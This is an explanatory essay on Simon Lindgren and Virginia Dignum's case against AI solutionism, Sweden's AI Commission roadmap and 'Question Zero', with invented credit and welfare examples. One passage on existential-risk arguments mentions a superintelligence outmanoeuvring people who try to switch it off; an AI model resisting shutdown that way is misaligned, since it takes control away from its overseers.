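# Simon Lindgren and Virginia Dignum on moving beyond AI solutionism

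## The joint texts and the ideas behind them

Simon Lindgren, a sociologist, and Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, are professors at Umeå University in northern Sweden. Together they have argued against AI solutionism, the belief that artificial intelligence (AI) can solve almost any problem, including social problems, if people build it well and manage its side effects. Their main joint text is a ten-page chapter from 2023, "Beyond AI Solutionism: Toward a Multi-Disciplinary Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Society". In multidisciplinary research, the alternative named in the subtitle, several disciplines work on a subject side by side. In December 2024 they raised the same concern about Swedish AI policy in a short piece with Jason Tucker, who works on AI and health policy.

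Lindgren directs DIGSUM, an interdisciplinary research centre that studies the social dimensions of digital technology. On his Umeå University page, he says he studies politics, power and resistance where society and digital technologies meet. He uses computational methods to analyse text and map social networks, and also does critical studies of political language.

Dignum is professor of responsible AI, a field concerned with designing, using and regulating AI so that people remain accountable for it. On Umeå University's page *Virginia Dignum*, she describes her research as ranging from formal theories of how software agents and organisations interact to practical applications and simulations. She also directs the AI Policy Lab, which Umeå University's *The AI Policy Exchange Forum (AIPEX)* (2025) describes as an interdisciplinary centre for studying how AI affects society and how policy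 can respond. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a large Swedish research funder, pays part of the lab's costs. According to a review of her book *The AI Paradox* in The Nation (2026), she has worked in AI since the 1980s and has advised the European Commission, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum, among others.

### From a seminar talk to a policy debate

Lindgren used the chapter's title for a talk in autumn 2021, about two years before the chapter came out. The talk was part of #frAIday, a Friday lecture series that Umeå's Centre for Transdisciplinary AI organises. Umeå University's archive of the series lists him as the only speaker. Dignum lectured in the same series that term, on a feminist and relational conception of AI.

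In Umeå University's abstract for *Beyond AI Solutionism*, Lindgren writes that many current discussions treat the widespread adoption of AI as inevitable. He also sees in them a growing, mostly unspoken belief that AI can solve anything as long as someone handles the side effects. He replies that "AI is not magic" and does not solve all our problems. He promises to show what a critical social science perspective can contribute to multidisciplinary projects, and to introduce concepts for challenging the idea that properly constructed AI could deal with social problems "from unfair credit checks to racism and sexism".

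The abstract is good evidence of what Lindgren meant by the title in 2021, but only indirect evidence of what he and Dignum wrote under it two years later. He wrote the abstract alone, in the first person, for an audience at his own university, and Dignum's name on the chapter does not commit her to everything in the abstract.

Lindgren and Dignum both spoke at Umeå University's *AI and Solutionism*, a 45-minute lunchtime panel on 17 June 2022. The other speakers were Markus Naarttijärvi from law, Karin Danielsson from informatics, and Tom Lenaerts, visiting from the Université Libre de Bruxelles. Bram Vaassen, a philosopher, moderated. The announcement is unsigned, so its wording is the organisers' rather than Lindgren's or Dignum's, but it gives a fuller account of AI solutionism than the abstract of the talk.

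The organisers accepted that automation and digital platforms bring real benefits, but they complained that promoters exaggerate what AI can already do. They pointed to "AI" products in which people do much of the work through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They wrote that promoters also overpromise, making AI appear able to tackle virtually every problem if applied in the "correct" way, which usually goes unexplained. They expected the hype to leave problems unsolved, because the AI is inadequate or does not exist yet, and to leave approaches that don't use AI with too few resources. The panel was to ask what AI researchers do to drive or counter the hype, how they should act within the present research system, how they might change it, and which laws they should propose.

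The announcement gives no figures or worked examples for either kind of damage. Its claims about capability describe the AI of mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, and systems have become far more capable since. This progress has less effect on the complaint about resources, because a city that spends its crime-prevention budget on prediction software has less left for youth workers even if the software works.

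The chapter came next. It is number 14 in the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Lindgren edited for the academic publisher Edward Elgar, and it occupies pages 163 to 172. The book is enormous. Jürgen Rudolph, who reviewed it in *Book review of Lindgren, Simon (Ed., 2023)* (2024), counted 76 chapters by 127 authors and remarked that a reader could use the volume as a weapon. Its seven parts cover:

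- conceptual discussions of AI and critical theory
- the ways people imagine and talk about AI
- political economy, meaning the relations of ownership, labour and state power within which people make and use a technology
- transparency, ethics and regulation
- bias and discrimination
- politics and activism
- automation in particular areas of society, such as policing, schools and health care

Lindgren placed the joint chapter in the conceptual part, between a chapter on digital humanism and one on social memory. He could have put it with ethics and regulation, which is closer to Dignum's usual work. The placement suggests that the chapter is more about how to think about AI than about rules for it.

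Several people from the Umeå events also wrote for the book. Naarttijärvi contributed a chapter on AI and the rule of law, and Danielsson co-wrote one on AI and fluid identities, so four of the five panellists appear in it. Tucker also wrote a chapter, on global health, with Michael Strange. The joint chapter therefore came out of an existing circle of colleagues, and one of its two authors was also the editor who accepted it. It probably had some outside check, because the catalogue record of another chapter in the same part, Eran Fisher's *AI, critical knowledge and subjectivity* (2023), lists that text as peer-reviewed. The record dates the book to 14 November 2023. Rudolph praised the Handbook warmly, but from the conceptual part he singled out chapters by Peter Bloom, by Simona Chiodo, and by Abeba Birhane and Zeerak Talat, but not the one by Lindgren and Dignum.

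Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum published their latest joint text, *The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero*, in the first week of December 2024 on the website of WASP-HS, a Swedish research programme on AI in relation to the humanities and society. Dignum was the programme's scientific director at the time of the 2021 lectures, and the programme also funded the project on AI and health to which the piece belongs. Lund University's catalogue files the piece under popular science, and the university's list *Jason Edward Tucker* has it as a web publication, so it is a contribution to public debate rather than a research article.

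The three were responding to a roadmap that Sweden's AI Commission had delivered the month before. The government had decided in December 2023 to appoint the commission to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of AI in the country. "Question Zero" is whether to use AI for a given purpose at all. The organisers of a workshop at HHAI (2026), a conference on hybrid human and artificial intelligence, later described it as "asking before building".

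Lindgren and Dignum have published only ten pages of academic argument and one web article together, the latter with a third author. Most of their thinking about AI is in separate work, such as Lindgren's book *Critical Theory of AI* and Dignum's *The AI Paradox*. The joint texts also rely a good deal on older concepts that other people coined.

### Solutionism and the technological fix

The current use of the word "solutionism" comes mainly from Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born writer on technology and politics, and his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. Morozov borrowed the word from architecture and urban planning to describe the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neatly defined problems with computable answers, often before anyone has established what the problem is or whether there is one. One of his examples was BinCam, an experimental kitchen bin with a smartphone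 in its lid. The phone photographed what the household threw away, and the pictures went onto Facebook, where other people could see who recycled badly. Such a bin might well raise recycling rates, but Morozov worried about what else changes when a civic duty becomes a game with an audience.

AI solutionism is narrower than solutionism in general because it concerns one family of technologies, but its promise is larger. An article in The Conversation defines it as the philosophy that machine learning algorithms, given enough data, can solve all of humanity's problems. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system infers patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. One of the article's examples is Facebook, which long believed that algorithms could find and stop misinformation and hate speech, and then, under pressure from legislators, promised more than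 10,000 human reviewers. Another is an algorithm that gave American judges risk scores for sentencing and turned out to amplify racial discrimination.

These cases show that particular systems disappointed. They are weaker evidence against the belief itself, because a believer can correctly answer that the systems were early ones and that much better ones have followed. Lindgren accounts for that answer in the abstract of his talk, where he describes someone who already admits that AI can discriminate but regards discrimination as a side effect that better construction will remove. Someone can therefore accept every documented harm and still be an AI solutionist in his sense.

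Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, describe an extreme view they call sociotechnical dogmatism, which holds that only better technology can solve society's inefficiencies and imperfections. This is a stronger claim than AI solutionism, because a solutionist can accept that a new law or a larger staff would also work. They contrast this dogmatism with a sociotechnical scepticism that stresses the unacceptable risks of AI, and find some merit in both views but consider both too limiting. The term AI solutionism also appears in debates about research policy. Nutas (2024), in *AI solutionism as a barrier to sustainability transformations in research and innovation*, uses it to criticise a growing reliance on technical answers to questions of sustainability, and asks for more room for competing values and more modesty about what researchers know.

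Not every technical remedy is solutionist. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised the phrase "technological fix" in the 1960s as praise for a device that reduces a social problem without anyone first having to change people's habits or institutions. Seat belts, for example, save the lives of careless drivers as well as careful ones. A fix is a particular measure that can be checked to see if it works, whereas solutionism is a general expectation that such a fix can be found.

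The credit checks in Lindgren's abstract can illustrate the difference between a technological fix and solutionism. Suppose a bank discovers that its scoring model lowers women's scores for career breaks, and its engineers remove that variable. That is a technological fix, and perhaps a good one. If the bank's managers conclude that lending is now fair and that unequal pay can be solved the same way, they have become solutionists. Rudolph reports that Ana Pop Stefanija makes a similar distinction in the Handbook. She argues that problems caused by deep imbalances of power need systemic responses rather than technical fixes, and that people should settle whether AI belongs in a decision before they turn to it for answers.

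### Technological determinism

Lindgren's abstract pairs solutionism with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. At the imaginary bank, a determinist would say that automatic scoring is coming whatever anyone prefers, so customers and regulators have to accept it. The opposing view is that people decided to build the scoring system, and other people could refuse it or require a different one. Kalle Eriksson takes this view in a Handbook chapter on the Swedish debate about automation. Rudolph summarizes him as saying that the analyst's work begins with debunking the myth that technological progress is unstoppable.

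Determinism and solutionism often occur together. Green European Journal's *A Socio-Ecological Vision for AI* lists them as two of three connected myths, the third being that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence. But a person can hold one without the other. A pessimist may think that AI's spread is unstoppable and will make most social problems worse. An enthusiast may think that AI could end poverty, but that its spread depends on whether voters choose to fund it. Evidence against one belief is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other, so the abstract, which combines them in a single sentence, needs an argument for each.

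### Critical theory and responsible AI

Lindgren and Dignum come to these beliefs from different traditions. Lindgren's is critical theory, which began with the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers and social researchers of the 1920s and 1930s. In Rudolph's summary, Max Horkheimer, one of the school's leaders, held that research should analyse present social and economic conditions down to their roots, in order to free people and help create a world that satisfies human needs. Critical theory thus studies power and domination with the aim of changing them, unlike sociology that only describes.

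Researchers in critical AI studies, the field of the Handbook, treat AI in this spirit, as a social and political object, and ask whose interests it serves. In the bank's case, they would ask who profits from scoring, why so many households depend on credit, and who has the power to change the terms. Manuel Carabantes's chapter on opacity takes the same approach. Engineers commonly treat opacity, the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reaches its results, as a technical shortcoming. In Rudolph's account, Carabantes adds that companies and governments keep their systems secret and that most of the public lacks the knowledge to understand them, and concludes that opacity mainly serves the powerful organisations that use AI for surveillance, influence and profit.

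Work of this kind can be compatible with building AI. Birhane and Talat end their Handbook chapter with Te Hiku NLP, a project in which speakers of te reo Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand, made speech technology to help revive the language. In ten days, 2,500 participants produced 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech, and the resulting recognition model reached 86 per cent accuracy. Birhane and Talat count the project as decolonial AI because speakers of the language helped make the system and had their own purpose for it.

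Dignum's tradition, responsible AI, is closer to the technology and the law. It covers how to design, use and regulate AI so that people remain accountable for it and it respects human values. Her profile page includes questions for philosophers and lawyers as well as programmers: which moral issues arise when groups of autonomous software agents act, how to regulate what they do, and how they could reason about morality themselves. In the case of the bank, a specialist in responsible AI would ask who is accountable for a wrongful refusal, whether the applicant can contest it, and what the law should require before the system is used.

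In an earlier article for the computing newsletter *AI Matters*, Dignum argued that policy has to determine human responsibility for developing and deploying intelligent systems, because automating decisions otherwise leaves a responsibility gap. She argued that good rules encourage people to develop technical and legal ways to comply, and rejected the idea that regulation kills innovation. She also called for more disciplines to be involved in work on AI and for attention to cultural differences, including those in education, religion and language, since AI now operates across all of them.

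## The argument against AI solutionism

Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. People treat the wide adoption of AI as inevitable.
2. They therefore confine the debate to managing AI's side effects.
3. Problems such as racism, sexism and unfair credit checks have social causes, which better-built systems do not remove.
4. So people should first ask whether to use AI, and for what.

The first three steps come from Lindgren's 2021 abstract, though he leaves some of the connections between them implicit. In the text on Umeå University's website, he does not write that racism and sexism have social causes, but such causes are the obvious reason why AI would fail to cure them.

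The fourth step is the subject of the 2024 article, in which Lindgren and colleagues accused Sweden's AI Commission of dodging Question Zero. Dignum and Tucker have since helped to organise HHAI's *Question Zero* workshop (2026), where the question became under what conditions it is responsible to build and deploy an AI system for a given problem. This wording allows that doing so may sometimes be responsible. The organisers also wanted participants to discuss when to withdraw a system already in use.

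Swedish policy gives some support to this picture of the debate. The government's *Sweden's AI Strategy* refers to a "necessary transition" and aims to maximise AI's benefits, reduce its risks and increase trust in it. TechSverige, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the AI commission's 75 proposals in *AI Commission raises the bar for government* (2024) and warned that Sweden was already behind. But "necessary" can mean desirable as well as unavoidable, and a minister who wants hospitals to use AI because she has compared it with the alternatives is not a determinist. Some politicians also do more than address side effects. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses outright, including certain kinds of social scoring.

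It is also unclear how many people hold the belief Lindgren rejects. Watson and colleagues think that few fully accept the strong version. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that more technology can solve any material problem. Racism is not obviously a material problem, so even Andreessen may not be claiming what Lindgren rejects. But like Lindgren, the organisers of *Resisting AI Solutionism*, a 2025 workshop for researchers in human-computer interaction, saw people treating AI as a necessary and unquestioned answer to social problems.

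Some critics go much further than Lindgren and Dignum. The debate piece *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* describes the consensus similarly, as the belief that AI can solve most major problems once someone deals with its downsides, but concludes that AI is irredeemably harmful. Anyone who accepts this conclusion has already answered Question Zero for every case.

### A credit example

Lindgren's abstract mentions unfair credit checks without working through a case. The figures below are invented for illustration and are not Lindgren's or Dignum's.

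Groups A and B each have 1,000 people applying for the same loan. Low-risk applicants default 5% of the time and high-risk applicants 30%. Group A has 800 low-risk applicants. Group B has only 500, because employers have long kept its members in insecure jobs. The bank's model sorts low-risk from high-risk applicants without error.

If the bank approves only low-risk applicants, it accepts 80% of group A and 50% of group B. It makes 1,300 loans and should expect 65 defaults. The approval rates are 30 percentage points apart even though the model has put everyone in the right category.

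Now suppose the bank wants to make the same number of loans but divide them equally. It approves 650 people from each group, safest first. All 650 in group A are low-risk, which gives 32.5 expected defaults. In group B the bank runs out of low-risk applicants after 500 loans (25 defaults) and has to take 150 high-risk ones (45 defaults). The total is 102.5. The bank could also pick 650 from each group by lottery, which would be far worse:

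| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk applicants only | 800 | 500 | 65 |
| Equal numbers, safest first | 650 | 650 | 102.5 |
| Equal numbers, by lottery | 650 | 650 | 178.75 |

Engineers can answer the technical questions here. They can estimate the risks, work out the drawbacks of each rule, and show that the lottery achieves the same equality as the safest-first rule but leads to about 76 more defaults.

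Whether equal approval is worth 37.5 extra defaults is a political question, and people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about it. Under the equal rule, 150 low-risk people in group A are refused loans they would otherwise have received. In group B, 150 high-risk people gain loans, but about 45 of them will default, which may leave them worse off than if they had been refused. Shareholders, other borrowers or taxpayers also have to cover the losses.

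Neither choice changes the reasons group B is riskier. It has 500 high-risk applicants both before and after the bank changes its rule. (Loans might reduce that number in time, if people use them to buy a car and get to a better job, but defaults might also increase it.) If secure jobs raised the number of low-risk applicants in group B to 800, the bank could return to its first rule and approve 80% of both groups, with a default rate of 5%. It would no longer have to choose between equal approval and few defaults, even with the same model.

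### Is the spread of AI inevitable?

In a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, Dignum argued against treating AI as inevitable. She compared the usual attitude to AI with how people think about the weather. They can take an umbrella but cannot stop the rain, and policymakers likewise think they can only deal with AI's consequences. Dignum called this false because people build AI and so have options, starting with not building it. She added that talk of inevitability makes people feel powerless, and that the heads of large technology companies have an interest in controlling such talk.

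Dignum is right that people make AI, unlike the weather, but that isn't enough to support her conclusion. People make traffic jams too, and no single driver can prevent one. She also said that a very small group makes most of the decisions about AI, so anyone outside that group may well have as little control over it as over the weather. Her argument shows that AI could take a different course if the right people acted differently, but not that they will, or that Sweden could bring this about alone.

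A country, school or hospital has more control over whether it uses AI for a particular purpose, and there are real cases to examine. In *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, Duarte, Kherroubi Garcia and colleagues (2025) gathered examples of people defying the idea that AI is inevitable and sorted them under the four verbs of the title. Their sources include reports on the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, small towns fighting data centres, and Māori efforts to save their language from Big Tech. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* uses the same four categories for a longer list. Nearly six in ten of its entries with a known region come from the "Global Majority", roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America, though the compilers deliberately focused on those places.

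Both groups looked specifically for resistance, so their cases show that people can push back against AI, but not how often they succeed. AI could still spread almost everywhere else after a hundred successful refusals. Critics of the AI Act writing for Transforming Society deny that an unfettered rollout of AI is inevitable, but concede that it is currently the most likely outcome.

Some opponents of AI solutionism do not expect to stop AI. Rogers (2025), in *Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World*, observes that people have mostly given up a technology when a better one replaced it, as happened with VHS tapes, and that the Luddites' revolt against weaving machinery failed. Rogers neither wants a ban on language models nor thinks one would work, and instead recommends slower, more deliberate use, with non-use as a serious option. BCcampus' *Against Inevitability*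 similarly accepts that some teachers will use AI and others will not, and is more concerned with whether teachers are still allowed to decide.

This more modest position is enough for the fourth step. A school can decide whether AI should mark its essays even if AI's general spread is certain, so Lindgren and Dignum do not have to show that this spread is avoidable.

### General intelligence and the distraction argument

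In *The AI Paradox*, published in February 2026, Dignum considers the supposed goal of AI development, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a confused idea. AGI would be a system that matches human intelligence in every area. Tarnoff reports in *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* (2026) that she compares the idea to expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying. She also argues that human intelligence developed through cooperation and group life, so the search for superintelligence in a single machine leads back to people working together. She made the same point to the Carnegie Council, saying that if AGI means a system more intelligent than any one person, two people in conversation already qualify.

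Dignum's complaint is partly about solutionism. She said companies sell AGI as something that will solve all our problems for us. She recalled Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, saying roughly that the climate problem is too big for people to solve, so we should invest massively in AI and let it find the answer. Dignum objects that money invested in AI can't be invested in something else.

The aeroplane comparison is weaker than it looks. Aeroplanes took most of the ocean liners' passengers even though they cannot do everything birds do, such as lay eggs. For a worker or a government, what a system can do usually matters more than whether it thinks like a human. The point about cooperation is also inconclusive, because AI systems can work in teams too.

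Dignum reasons that people control AI because they build it. Tarnoff objects that not even the makers of a language model can say precisely why it gives a particular response, so he would restrict AI to certain areas of life. He thus criticizes Dignum's optimism but also answers her question about what to use AI for.

Critics of AGI often add that fear of a future superintelligence distracts from the harm AI does now. Dignum comes close to saying so. She rejects the picture of AI as an uncontrollable threat. She also criticised *Magnifica humanitas*, the Vatican's recent document on AI, for making AI the central problem of the age and leaving little room for the people AI already harms. But she was objecting to the prominence of AI in general, not specifically to worries about existential risk (in this debate, mostly human extinction).

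Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the distraction argument into formal shape, drawing on a *Nature* editorial and on critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation
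- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than talk of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Google took its Gemini image generator offline over biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests the company does not focus only on the distant future. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, because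 removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction, but they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the group is not entirely disinterested. However, an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi is consistent with the group's position. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that people exposed to stories of existential risk worried more about catastrophe and no less about current harms. Funders and regulators may behave differently from individuals, though. The same overview cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas do make documented harms less visible.

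If the distraction argument fails, the four steps still stand, because none of them depends on it. So does Dignum's point about money, which concerns hopes for AGI more than fears of it. Although people can worry about two things at once, money spent on one thing is not available for another. But she did not estimate in the interview what the money would otherwise have achieved.

People who fear superintelligence may even be Dignum's allies on Question Zero, since calling for a pause is a way of asking whether to build. Swoboda and colleagues also examine the claim that humans would have several chances to stop a dangerous system. They put little trust in the later chances, such as switching the system off, because a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre the people trying to do it. That is a reason to ask Question Zero early, as Dignum wants.

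### What better technology can do

The third step is the easiest to challenge with examples of good engineering, because some technical repairs relieve social problems on a large scale. Watson and colleagues cite a health screening algorithm that affected millions of Americans and was biased against Black patients. It predicted what a patient's care would cost and treated that as a measure of need, although the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. In simulations, correcting the disparity nearly tripled the number of Black patients who would receive attention for chronic illness, even though the repair would leave racism itself unchanged.

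The credit example supports the same objection. If a model predicted perfectly which applicants would repay, the bank could approve all 900 in group A and all 825 in group B with no defaults, and the gap in approval rates would fall from 30 percentage points to 7.5. Real lenders cannot predict this accurately, because defaults depend on later events such as illness and redundancy. Watson and colleagues also cite research by Wang and others, who found that predictions about individuals have limits no redesign can remove. Still, better prediction alone could close part of the gap. Step three is therefore wrong if it means that better systems do not help, and plausible only if it means that they leave social causes in place.

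Watson and colleagues call both extremes in this debate reductive. Dogmatists, they argue, overlook the unjust means by which technology advances, while sceptics blame technology for evils found in most large organisations. They propose sociotechnical pragmatism, which means judging an AI system in its particular setting, by the goals of the people concerned and against the available alternatives.

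The comparison with alternatives is a useful addition to Question Zero, because anyone who asks whether to use AI also has to ask what would happen without it. A welfare office that turns down a predictive algorithm still has to ration housing vouchers. Often it sorts applicants into a few fixed categories, so people with quite different needs get the same treatment. Johnson and Zhang, whose study Watson and colleagues discuss, found that this sorting has drawbacks too and that algorithms might reduce inequality.

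The charge of being reductive mostly doesn't apply to Lindgren and Dignum's argument. Watson and colleagues most harshly criticise sceptics who deny that there are objective facts about society or standards for judging them, and a person can accept both and still think that a scoring model cannot fix insecure work. In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), Dignum also rejects both extremes and accepts that AI already outperforms humans at particular tasks.

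The remaining disagreement is about timing. Pragmatists want to try AI and see what works, and Watson and colleagues call opposition to it "on principle" nonsensical. The HHAI organisers want a justification before anyone deploys a system. The pragmatists seem right about a timetabling tool that a school can drop next term, but if a system decides who gets welfare benefits, some people may have lost their income before anyone knows whether it works.

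Another objection, prompted by progress in AI, is that the critics have underestimated the technology. The organisers of the 2022 panel at Umeå University accused promoters of overpromising what AI would be able to do in the near and long term. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real paid freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, running at high effort, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

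That progress badly weakens the charge about AI's future abilities, even if promoters in 2022 did exaggerate what their products could do. It also counts against Dignum's claim in *The AI Paradox* that AI struggles with creativity and complex reasoning.

The other parts of the argument are less affected. A freelance project has a client who wants something definite, but the bank has no definite goal until somebody chooses between fewer defaults and equal approval. A very capable AI could forecast the effects of both policies. It could even help with a social cause if researchers used it to find out why people in group B are stuck in insecure jobs and what would change that. But employers who profit from insecure work would still resist the remedy, and voters would still disagree about who should pay for it.

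Progress in AI makes a wrong answer to Question Zero more harmful. A hospital that refuses a system better than its own doctors will leave some patients undiagnosed. If it accepts one too quickly, it may hand over more decisions than it would have given to the weaker systems of 2022, and find them harder to take back.

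## What a multidisciplinary approach requires

To answer Question Zero well, an institution needs people who can study the problem as well as people who can build the system. Lindgren and Dignum want social scientists to take part from the start, before the problem is chosen.

In slides for a talk, Dignum (2025) wrote that before building a system, developers should consider its benefits and harms, look beyond what is feasible and profitable, and hear from marginalised people.

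Some of this is ordinary research. Before the biased health screening algorithm was launched, social scientists could have asked whether spending is a good measure of medical need. They would have needed only billing records and some knowledge of American health care, not AI. Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, notes that social scientists have careful methods for checking whether a measurement captures the intended concept, and that AI developers often skip this step.

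Social scientists often arrive too late to do this. Dignum, Casey and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines*, partly blame a division of labour that came out of the Human Genome Project, in which scientists and engineers develop the technology while lawyers, ethicists and social scientists handle its "ethical, legal and social issues". This puts social scientists "downstream", where they can speak for the public or criticise but have little influence on the engineers' goals.

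### One project, three ways of working

An invented example can show why it matters how disciplines work together. A municipal welfare office wants software to predict which people will soon stop needing income support, so that caseworkers can spend more time on everyone else. Its records list the 400 people who stopped receiving income support last year, but not their reasons. Of these people, 250 found work, 90 gave up because they could not cope with the paperwork, and 60 moved away.

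In a multidisciplinary project, the disciplines work side by side. Computer scientists train a model that counts all 400 as successes, a sociologist interviews claimants, and a lawyer writes a memo on the right of appeal. The sociologist may well discover the 90 who gave up, but by the time she reports, the model is finished and nobody has to change it. The model then predicts that people who struggle with paperwork will soon manage on their own, so caseworkers give them less help.

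In an interdisciplinary project, the disciplines combine their methods. Because of the sociologist's interviews, the computer scientists count only the 250 who found work. This removes 150 misleading examples, more than a third of the total. The lawyer insists that caseworkers must be able to explain a prediction to the claimant, which rules out some kinds of model. These changes make the software much better, but the team is still building what the office ordered.

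A transdisciplinary project also includes people from outside academia, in this case claimants and caseworkers, who help choose the question. They might tell the researchers that the 14-page form causes more trouble than the office's priorities do. A shorter form could keep some of the 90 from giving up, and the office might then need different software or none at all.

Real projects are less tidy. A persuasive sociologist can change a multidisciplinary project, and claimants may turn out to want the prediction software.

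Lindgren and Dignum do not use these words consistently. Their chapter's subtitle uses "multi-disciplinary", the least demanding of the three. *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI* (Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues, 2023) also called for multidisciplinary research that joins the humanities and social sciences with engineering. A year later, Dignum and her co-authors deliberately chose "interdisciplinary", and applied it to everything from simple cooperation to work that overturns a discipline's assumptions. Working side by side is probably not enough for Question Zero, because the engineers can finish their part without reading anyone else's.

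### Sweden's roadmap

The December 2024 debate piece addressed the same issue in national policy. DIGSUM announced it under the title "AI is not the answer, until we know the question" and named Lindgren as the lead author. Lindgren reposted the announcement, which included a warning that Sweden's roadmap risked neglecting the critical role of research in the social sciences and humanities. Lindgren and colleagues summarized the piece as reflections on the roadmap's need for Question Zero.

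The commission had delivered the roadmap seven months before its deadline because it considered political decisions urgent. Sweden had fallen from 17th to 25th place in the Global AI Index within a year. The proposals included new inquiries, assignments for public agencies and more state funding, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government* (2024). Ericsson's *AI Commission delivers urgent roadmap to Swedish Government* (2024) put the cost at 12.5 billion kronor over five years. Ericsson was not neutral, since its chief executive advised the commission and a former chief executive chaired it.

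The AI Commission listed ten things that a well-functioning AI "ecosystem" needs, including electricity, data, computing power, research, venture capital and political leadership. For the public sector, it mainly proposed an AI workshop, a shared infrastructure where agencies could develop systems together.

The commission (AI-kommissionen in Swedish) wrote that the development of AI "is not fated" and that AI is not the best solution to every problem. This clearly rejects technological determinism and accepts the principle behind Question Zero, but none of the ten elements is a procedure for deciding whether an agency needs AI. The chair wrote that the report concentrated on making the spread of AI as rapid, safe, comprehensive and positive as possible. The commission's press conference slides announced that AI would change everything and warned of danger in delay.

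The charge therefore fairly describes the commission's priorities. But the government deserves some of the blame, because a commission appointed to promote AI was unlikely to spend much time on reasons to use less of it.

The complaint about social science needs a qualification too. KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, quoted a passage in which the commission wanted AI expertise in many fields, including the humanities and social sciences. KTH asked the government to make sure that the money reached them. The commission did consider these fields, but in that passage it treated them as places where AI expertise should grow. A historian could meet that goal by learning to search archives with AI, without questioning how AI is used.

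Lund University supported the need for a strategy but described AI as a sociotechnical area that covers many academic subjects. Fackförbundet ST (2025), a union for civil servants, found the commission's view of public administration shallow and rather one-sided. It thought the commission lacked a basic understanding of the democratic values behind independent agencies and local self-government, and should have used all the time it had been given. Social science could have added some of this understanding, since political scientists study why a country might want independent agencies even if they slow down data sharing.

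According to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, the government adopted most of the plan's measures in 2025, and they address major parts of the commission's proposals. The Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency are setting up the AI workshop. More than 100 agencies, county boards and universities have received assignments or reporting duties on data and AI, and 25 agencies had to report how they use AI and what risks they see. The government has also proposed letting the police use real-time facial recognition in public places.

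The plan's section on a "human-centric approach" covers privacy, technology in social services and help for people who have trouble with digital services. These measures are useful, but none of them requires an agency to justify using AI. The Gender Equality Agency's task is somewhat closer to the research Lindgren and Dignum want, because it involves examining a method for countering gender inequality at agencies that use AI to support decisions, but it still takes their use of AI as given.

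Later decisions mostly concern supervision. In June 2026, the government gave several agencies, including the telecoms, privacy, financial and medicines regulators, responsibilities under the EU's AI Act (Regeringskansliet, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt Al-förordningen*, 2026). In September, it appointed an investigator to analyse how Sweden's principle of public access to official documents applies when agencies use AI (Regeringskansliet, *Tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen analyseras med anledning av ökad användning av AI*, 2026). Better access to documents could help outsiders ask Question Zero, if the agencies have written down why they chose AI. But an agency that has to report its progress on AI may find a new system easier to explain than the lack of one.

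### Disciplines that challenge each other

Dignum has gone further with other co-authors in describing how researchers should work together. *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines* (Dignum, Casey and colleagues, 2023) had 20 authors, and seven of them, including Tucker, published the revised version in 2024. Simon Lindgren did not contribute to either version.

The seven criticise "bridge building", in which researchers exchange ideas and methods but leave their disciplines unchanged. A dominant discipline can control who takes part and turn the other into a service. They instead adopt the "agonistic-antagonistic" mode that Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys described in 2008. In this mode, researchers dispute the assumptions of existing disciplines, including their own. At the welfare office, the sociologist would object to treating an exit from benefits as a success,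 and the computer scientist might object to drawing conclusions about hundreds of people from a dozen interviews.

The humanities and social sciences would also have to change. Dignum and colleagues think these disciplines have mostly treated intelligence as something human and need new methods to study artificial systems.

They propose seven guidelines, here in shortened form:

1. Recognise what such research contributes on problems that fall between disciplines.
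2. Ask researchers who use a single discipline to justify it.
3. Judge quality by how well the research involves the people concerned and contributes to change.
4. Value new ideas and methods that could transform a field.
5. Support researchers who do not belong to an existing discipline.
6. Demand that AI research go beyond technological solutionism.
7. Give the research time.

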